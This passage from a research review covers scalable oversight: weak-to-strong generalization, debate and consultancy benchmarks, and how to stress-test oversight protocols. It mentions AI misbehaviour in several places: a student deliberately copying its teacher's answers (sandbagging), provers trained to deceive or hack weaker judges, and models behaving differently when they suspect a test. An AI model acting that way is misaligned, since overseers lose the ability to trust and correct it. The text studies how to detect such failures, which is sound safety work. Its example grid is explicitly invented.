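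On chess, crossing the capability gap between teacher and student in stages helped. The teacher labelled data for a slightly larger model, which labelled data for a larger one, which labelled data for the final student. This resembles nested oversight and is a rare experimental test of such a chain. But in preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

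### When a student can exceed its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its *misfit*, meaning how much it still disagrees with the teacher after training. For squared error, the reason is geometric. Suppose that the set of functions the student can learn is convex (it contains every average of its members) and includes the truth, and that the student picks the function in this set closest to the teacher's labels. Then

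$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}.$$

If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.10 and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has no misfit and does not improve on it. This bound depends heavily on its assumptions, because a student that cannot represent the truth may disagree with its teacher without being closer to the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity requirement and gives a condition under which a larger student helps.

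How much the student gains depends on the kind of mistakes its teacher makes. If a teacher mislabels a random 20% of examples, no simple rule predicts its mistakes, so a student with limited data tends to learn the true pattern. If the teacher is wrong about every sarcastic film review, the student has a consistent rule to copy. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same distinction in a mathematical model of linear regression, where the student can filter out the teacher's noise but is limited by concepts the teacher lacks.

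The gains can be large in favourable cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks and finds a case where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. It also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher.

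More training can undo the gain. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with wide gaps, students often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data, apparently because they began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, observe a similar pattern in small image-style networks when data are plentiful: the student corrects labels early on, but overtraining can then make it worse. More labels can also hurt. In one setting analysed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. In another, the student must exceed a minimum width, and extra labels then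 help.

These theories concern much simpler systems than language models, so they explain the mixed results better than they predict what a particular student will do. Burns and colleagues did find, reassuringly, that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. But the researchers warn that future models may learn human mistakes very well from training on so much human writing, which could make a human teacher's errors much easier to copy than a small model's.

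### Errors that teacher and student share

A student cannot easily correct a teacher's mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much this matters with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. Their similarity measure is based on how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what would be expected by chance given their accuracies.

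Students gained less when they resembled their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy between teacher and student accounted for most of this. Controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically.

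The "weak" teachers in this experiment were smaller than the students but initially more accurate. The teachers, already trained for the tasks, averaged 79.2%, while the students averaged 75.1% before training. Students trained on the teachers' labels reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students trained on true labels. Some of the students' improvement may therefore have come from learning what the teachers knew, rather than from drawing out knowledge the students already had. Goel and colleagues found some evidence of this. On questions where the teacher was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42% of the time. Part of that must be chance, because even two students trained on true labels would disagree on some questions.

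Similarity between the judge and the model it grades also distorts judging. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 10 points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. They see this as a warning for AI oversight, and it surely is one for panels of equally strong judges. It is less informative about weak teachers and strong students, because they compared models of similar accuracy with each other. A wide capability gap could make the teacher's and student's errors less alike.

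### Replications and a near-perfect score

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, replicated the basic effect by using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to increase the effect failed, including retraining the student on its own improved labels. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who saw large benefits only when the gap between teacher and student was much wider.

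In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The student's task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, compared with 23% for two researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods.

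One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, shows where such gains can come from. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines this with the untrained student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, while the student gives A only a 20% chance. The odds for A are then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.375,$$

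or a probability of about 27%, so the method trains the student to prefer B. This works well if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

The method helps little when the student's initial judgments are poor. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data and gained half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the team suspects that a better way of eliciting them might have helped. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on code, where the student's untrained predictions were much worse.

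The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a scorer that used the true labels. An overseer of a superhuman model has no such scorer. The 97% therefore shows that a weak teacher's labels can be enough to train a student almost to its ceiling, but not that someone without true labels could find the right method.

### Two answers to a widening gap

Kirchner and colleagues widened the gap by shrinking the verifier. Burns and colleagues also held the teacher fixed and enlarged the student, which is closer to the situation of human overseers. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier that is too weak gives the prover no useful signal. A weak teacher can be less of a problem, because a larger student sometimes makes better use of the same labels. On chess, however, the larger student made worse use of them. The difference seems to depend on how readily the student can already do the task.

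That makes weak-to-strong training the more promising scheme for very wide gaps, but also the harder one to trust. A student that disagrees with its teacher may be correcting a mistake or making one, and the teacher often can't tell which. As EleutherAI argues, somebody must still verify that the student has generalised as intended. A prover-verifier game at least produces a verifier that can reject individual answers, and its training includes a prover that tries to deceive the verifier. The weak-to-strong experiments have no such adversary. A student that understood the task but deliberately gave its teacher's answers would look just like one that had failed to generalise.

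Both schemes also need true labels. The game uses them to train the prover and the verifier, and weak-to-strong experiments use them to train the teacher and to choose among methods. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on problems without them, but they could not test this because they trained on a single set of school mathematics problems.

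## What a robustness test of an oversight protocol should contain

Most experiments on oversight protocols report how accurate the judge was. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge can score well merely by trusting today's models, which usually tell the truth. In their example, OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer for over 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would score over 90% with no oversight.

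They propose measuring how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth. The model argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. If $p_T$ is the probability the judge gives the right answer in the first run, and $p_F$ the probability it gives the wrong answer in the second, the *agent score difference* is

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_T-\log p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the agent score difference (ASD) is about 0.29, so a model scores higher by telling the truth. In OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

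The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a coin flip assigns the consultant's answer, and the judge again gives that answer a probability of 0.8 when it is correct and 0.6 when it is wrong. The judge sides with the consultant every time and is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the consultant gets a higher reward for telling the truth, so training on these verdicts would push it towards honesty. The measures agree in a debate where two copies of a model speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same kind of transcript whichever answer we score, so $p_F=1-p_T$.

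Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five stronger agents, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. They used a version based on squared errors to avoid infinite logarithms. As printed, it simplifies to $2(p_T-p_F)$, which ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | ASD (squared-error version) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
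| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

By that formula, the lone judge gave the right answer a probability of about 81% on average, and the judge of the best debates about 86%, a modest gain from a small experiment. The low figures for consultancy are more striking, since judges who could question the consultant believed lies almost as readily as the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the questioning, but the consultants also had different instructions from the other agents, so the cause is uncertain.

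They also suggest a way to predict what happens as models improve. They estimate each agent's skill by its expected score, assuming that it leans towards whichever side scores higher, and then check whether more skilled agents have a higher ASD. In debate they did, but this partly follows from how the two quantities are defined. In a simultaneous debate where the judge puts probability $p>\tfrac12$ on the right answer, an agent that always takes the higher-scoring side scores $\log p$, and the ASD is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Both rise with $p$, whatever made the judge more confident. The same holds when the agent only leans towards the higher-scoring side, as they assumed. A test of the capability gap therefore needs a measure of skill that doesn't come from the judge's verdicts.

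### Separating the gap from the judge

The simplest way to measure the capability gap is to compare the share of problems each model solves alone, on the same kind of task as the test. Parameter counts and leaderboard scores track this only loosely. The problems used to measure skill should differ from those in the test, or a judge that happens to know several test answers will look both more skilled and better at judging. Wang recorded judges' own solving accuracy only late in the study, so could not use it to define the gap. If the protocol includes a critic, the test should also measure whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better at this.

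Let $J$ and $P$ be the judge's and prover's skill, each the logit of a solve rate, and let $G=P-J$ be the gap. If an experiment has only one prover, a better judge always means a smaller gap, so no amount of data can separate their effects. If each judge is one generation behind its prover, the gap never changes. Testing every prover with every judge avoids both problems, provided there are several of each (Wang had only two provers).

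The outcome to explain is the protocol's *lift*, its accuracy minus that of a baseline. A straight-line model can be written in two ways:

$$\text{lift}=a+b_JJ+b_PP=a+(b_J+b_P)J+b_PG.$$

In the second form, $b_P$ is the effect of widening the gap while keeping the same judge, and $b_J+b_P$ is the effect of improving both models while keeping the same gap. If only the gap matters, $b_J+b_P$ is zero.

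### Baselines and the choice of problems

Each combination of prover and judge needs at least three arms: the full protocol, a judge who sees only the solution, and open consultancy. The solution-only arm shows whether the protocol adds anything to the judge's own ability. Open consultancy shows whether the benefit requires an opponent or whether hearing the prover explain itself is enough. Accuracy under open consultancy depends on how honest the prover is, so the ASD is useful alongside it.

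The test should report every arm's score as well as the lift. A stronger judge can raise the baseline, as in Elasky and colleagues' coding debates, and a reader who sees only the smaller lift could wrongly conclude that debate had broken down.

The mix of right and wrong solutions also has to stay the same, because judge accuracy otherwise changes with the prover's accuracy. One solution is to collect a right and a wrong answer to each problem from each prover. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, its accuracy on this balanced set is

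$$\frac{1+(t-f)}{2}.$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, $t-f$ is the counterpart of the ASD. A 5-point gain in accuracy is a 10-point gain in $t-f$.

A robustness test requires problems that the strongest prover sometimes gets wrong and the weakest sometimes gets right. It also helps to avoid floors and ceilings. If the solution-only judge is right 97% of the time, no protocol can add more than 3 percentage points, and a flat line across provers would be little evidence about the effect of the gap. In Wang's comparison meant to test a judge smaller than its prover, the control judge already had a fooled fraction of 0.965, which left almost no room for the smaller judge to do worse. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing mathematics that their prover had not mastered. Elasky and colleagues surveyed existing benchmarks and found most either too easy or unreliably labelled.

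### Pressure, deception and unseen models

A protocol may work on fixed models and fail once a prover trains against it. The test should therefore raise optimisation pressure until the judge's $t-f$ falls below a level chosen beforehand. Best-of-$n$ selection is a cheap way to begin, but it doesn't reach very far. Keeping the best of $n$ answers moves a model from its starting point by at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

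in KL divergence, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. In one of Wang's comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter judge reached the threshold for hacking after training had moved the prover by 5.0 to 7.3, and a 7-billion-parameter judge at 13.5 to 15.8. To move a model that far by selection would take around two million answers per question. The comparison is rough, because reinforcement learning tends to cover more distance for the same gain in reward, but a protocol that survives best-of-16 has passed only a mild test.

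Three of Wang's four runs with the smaller prover and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge used up their budget before the judge was wrongly accepting half of the answers it had at first correctly rejected. Such a run gives only a lower bound on how much pressure the judge can withstand.

Some provers should also try to mislead the judge, since a protocol like OpenTrust looks excellent as long as the prover is honest. Kenton and colleagues found that reward soon overrode instructions to deceive. A better adversary, like the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues, would earn reward only when the judge accepts a wrong answer.

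Averages can hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest reporting the worst ASD as well as the average, because a single piece of undetected vulnerable code could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary tests are too small to rule out such rare failures. If a deceptive prover fails in all of 1,250 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.24%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would succeed about 2,400 times in a million attempts, even if it learned nothing new.

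The final comparison should use judge families and newer provers that played no part in designing the test, because a statistic chosen for its performance on a few data points often owes part of its lead to luck. Wang compared eight candidate statistics on eight pairings and picked the one that best predicted how deeply a judge would be hacked. Its correlation with the outcome on those pairings was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction before testing it on three new judges. The result was inconclusive and did not favour the chosen statistic over AUC.

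Researchers should also write down the skill measure, the baseline, the failure threshold and the predicted slopes before collecting data. Wang published a cryptographic fingerprint of each plan so that any later change could be detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test should detect. For an oversight protocol, the null test could run the same debate condition twice, and the positive control could give the judge the answer key for some questions.

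### How many judgments are enough

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with the solution alone, and a protocol raises this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, with different questions in the two arms, the test needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}250$$

independent judgments per arm. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

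Using the same questions in both arms is cheaper, because a hard question then lowers both scores and its difficulty largely cancels out. What matters is the share $d$ of questions that the judge gets right in one arm and wrong in the other:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}.$$

| Questions on which exactly one arm is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 40% (as if the arms were independent) | 1,250 |
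| 30% | 930 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

If the protocol changes 20% of the verdicts, correcting 12.5% and spoiling 7.5%, pairing halves the required sample size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for the same reason, but an arithmetic error in the worked example understates the benefit. The two models' scores there have a correlation of 0.5, which should halve the variance of their difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the stated assumptions require only about 730.

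Asking the judge for several verdicts on each question also lets a test detect smaller differences, up to a point. Under Miller's assumptions, with the slip corrected, the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions can detect falls from 12.9 points with one verdict per question to 6.8 points with ten. The extra verdicts average out the judge's randomness but add no new questions, so the 1,980 verdicts should not be treated as independent.

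Questions about the same text are not independent. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A test with that much dependence would need about nine times as many questions to match the precision of independent ones. A test that uses debates about stories therefore needs many stories as well as many questions.

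### A four-by-four example

The table below shows invented results for four provers and four judges. Each cell shows the protocol's improvement over a solution-only judge, in percentage points, based on 620 paired questions. Each step to a stronger prover or judge multiplies that model's odds of solving a problem by about 1.65, an increase of 0.5 on the logit scale.

| Lift, percentage points (invented) | Prover solves 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
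|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solves 27% | 8 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Judge solves 38% | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge solves 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Judge solves 62% | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

If the two arms disagree on 20% of questions, each lift has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so individual cells are not worth interpreting. Sixteen separate tests would have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive if the protocol had no effect and the tests were independent. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for multiple tests, but fitting one line to the whole grid uses the data better.

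The fit gives these changes in lift per step:

- A better judge with the same prover: +1.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.3).
- A better prover with the same judge: −1.8 points (−2.6 to −1.0).
- Both one step better: −0.3 points (−1.4 to +0.8).

A wider gap clearly makes this protocol perform worse. But the grid doesn't show whether it would do better or worse if judge and prover improved together, because that effect is the sum of two slopes that nearly cancel. The test would need about 28 times as many judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of 0.3 points per step. Its designers also couldn't claim that joint improvement has no effect on the protocol. If they had decided beforehand that any change smaller than half a point per step was negligible, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.5 and +0.5, and it doesn't.

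Now suppose they had also decided that a lift below 2 points isn't worth the cost. The protocol passes if the whole 95% interval for the fitted lift is above 2, fails if the whole interval is below 2, and is otherwise undecided. For the weakest judge, the results are:

| Prover's solve rate | Fitted lift (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | Passes |
| 62% | 4.2 (2.7 to 5.7) | Passes |
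| 73% | 2.4 (0.8 to 3.9) | Undecided |
| 82% | 0.5 (−1.3 to 2.4) | Undecided |
| 88% (not yet tested) | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.2) | Predicted to fail |

The last row is a prediction for a newer prover. A new test with 620 questions would add its own sampling error, so the measured lift should fall between −5.6 and +3.0 points. A lift of 5 points would be good evidence that the straight line is wrong. Publishing this range before the newer prover is available makes the result a fair test of the line.

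These intervals are too narrow if the aim is to learn about judges in general. They reflect the random choice of questions but not the choice of these four judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety benchmark with three model judges and found that differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Adding questions does not reduce that variance. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and the prompt were 53–70% too small.

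A simple check is to drop one judge at a time and refit the line. In the invented grid, the effect of a better prover then ranges from −1.4 to −2.1 points per step, so no single judge is responsible for it. A fuller analysis would treat judges, provers and questions as samples from larger populations. For questions, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. With only four judges, though, any estimate of how much judges vary will be very uncertain, which is another reason to test new judge families.

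With three arms, the grid takes about 30,000 judgments. That is feasible for model judges, but people taking 11 minutes per judgment would need about 5,500 hours. People also can't judge the same question afresh in a second arm, so each arm would need different people, and differences between them would reduce the benefit of pairing. A more realistic plan would be to run the full grid with models and add one row of human judges.

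### How far the results extend

The test depends on knowing the right answers, which mostly limits it to mathematics, code and other tasks with a reliable checker. Even there, the checker can be wrong. Wang examined 300 solutions that a judge had accepted and the automatic checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 17. Twelve of the 17 came from a single pairing of prover and judge, so the errors could distort a comparison between pairings. Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between problems and their tests while running debates on a coding benchmark, and built a corrected version. Disputed verdicts are a good place to look for such errors, as long as reviewers also check a sample of undisputed ones.

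Experts could supply the labels for research proposals or long reports, but only until models surpass those experts. A protocol might also do well on mathematics because a judge can check one step at a time, yet fail on a task where the parts are easy to verify but the overall conclusion is a matter of judgment.

Today's gaps may also be a poor guide to future ones, because a person overseeing a superhuman system may lack things that nobody has thought to take away from today's judges. Today's deceptive provers may be a poor guide too. The ASD relies on current models to act out dishonesty, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume models do this reasonably well. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-deployment testing, reports that several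 properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A more basic limit on extrapolation is the difficulty of the test. Once a prover solves every problem, its solve rate no longer measures how far ahead it is, and it makes no honest mistakes for the judge to catch. Adding harder problems helps only if someone can still establish the answers. The intervals in the example widen beyond the tested provers, but they account only for sampling error and assume that the trend stays linear. A protocol could lose two points of lift per step for several generations, then fail abruptly when a prover discovers an error that the judge makes on every problem.
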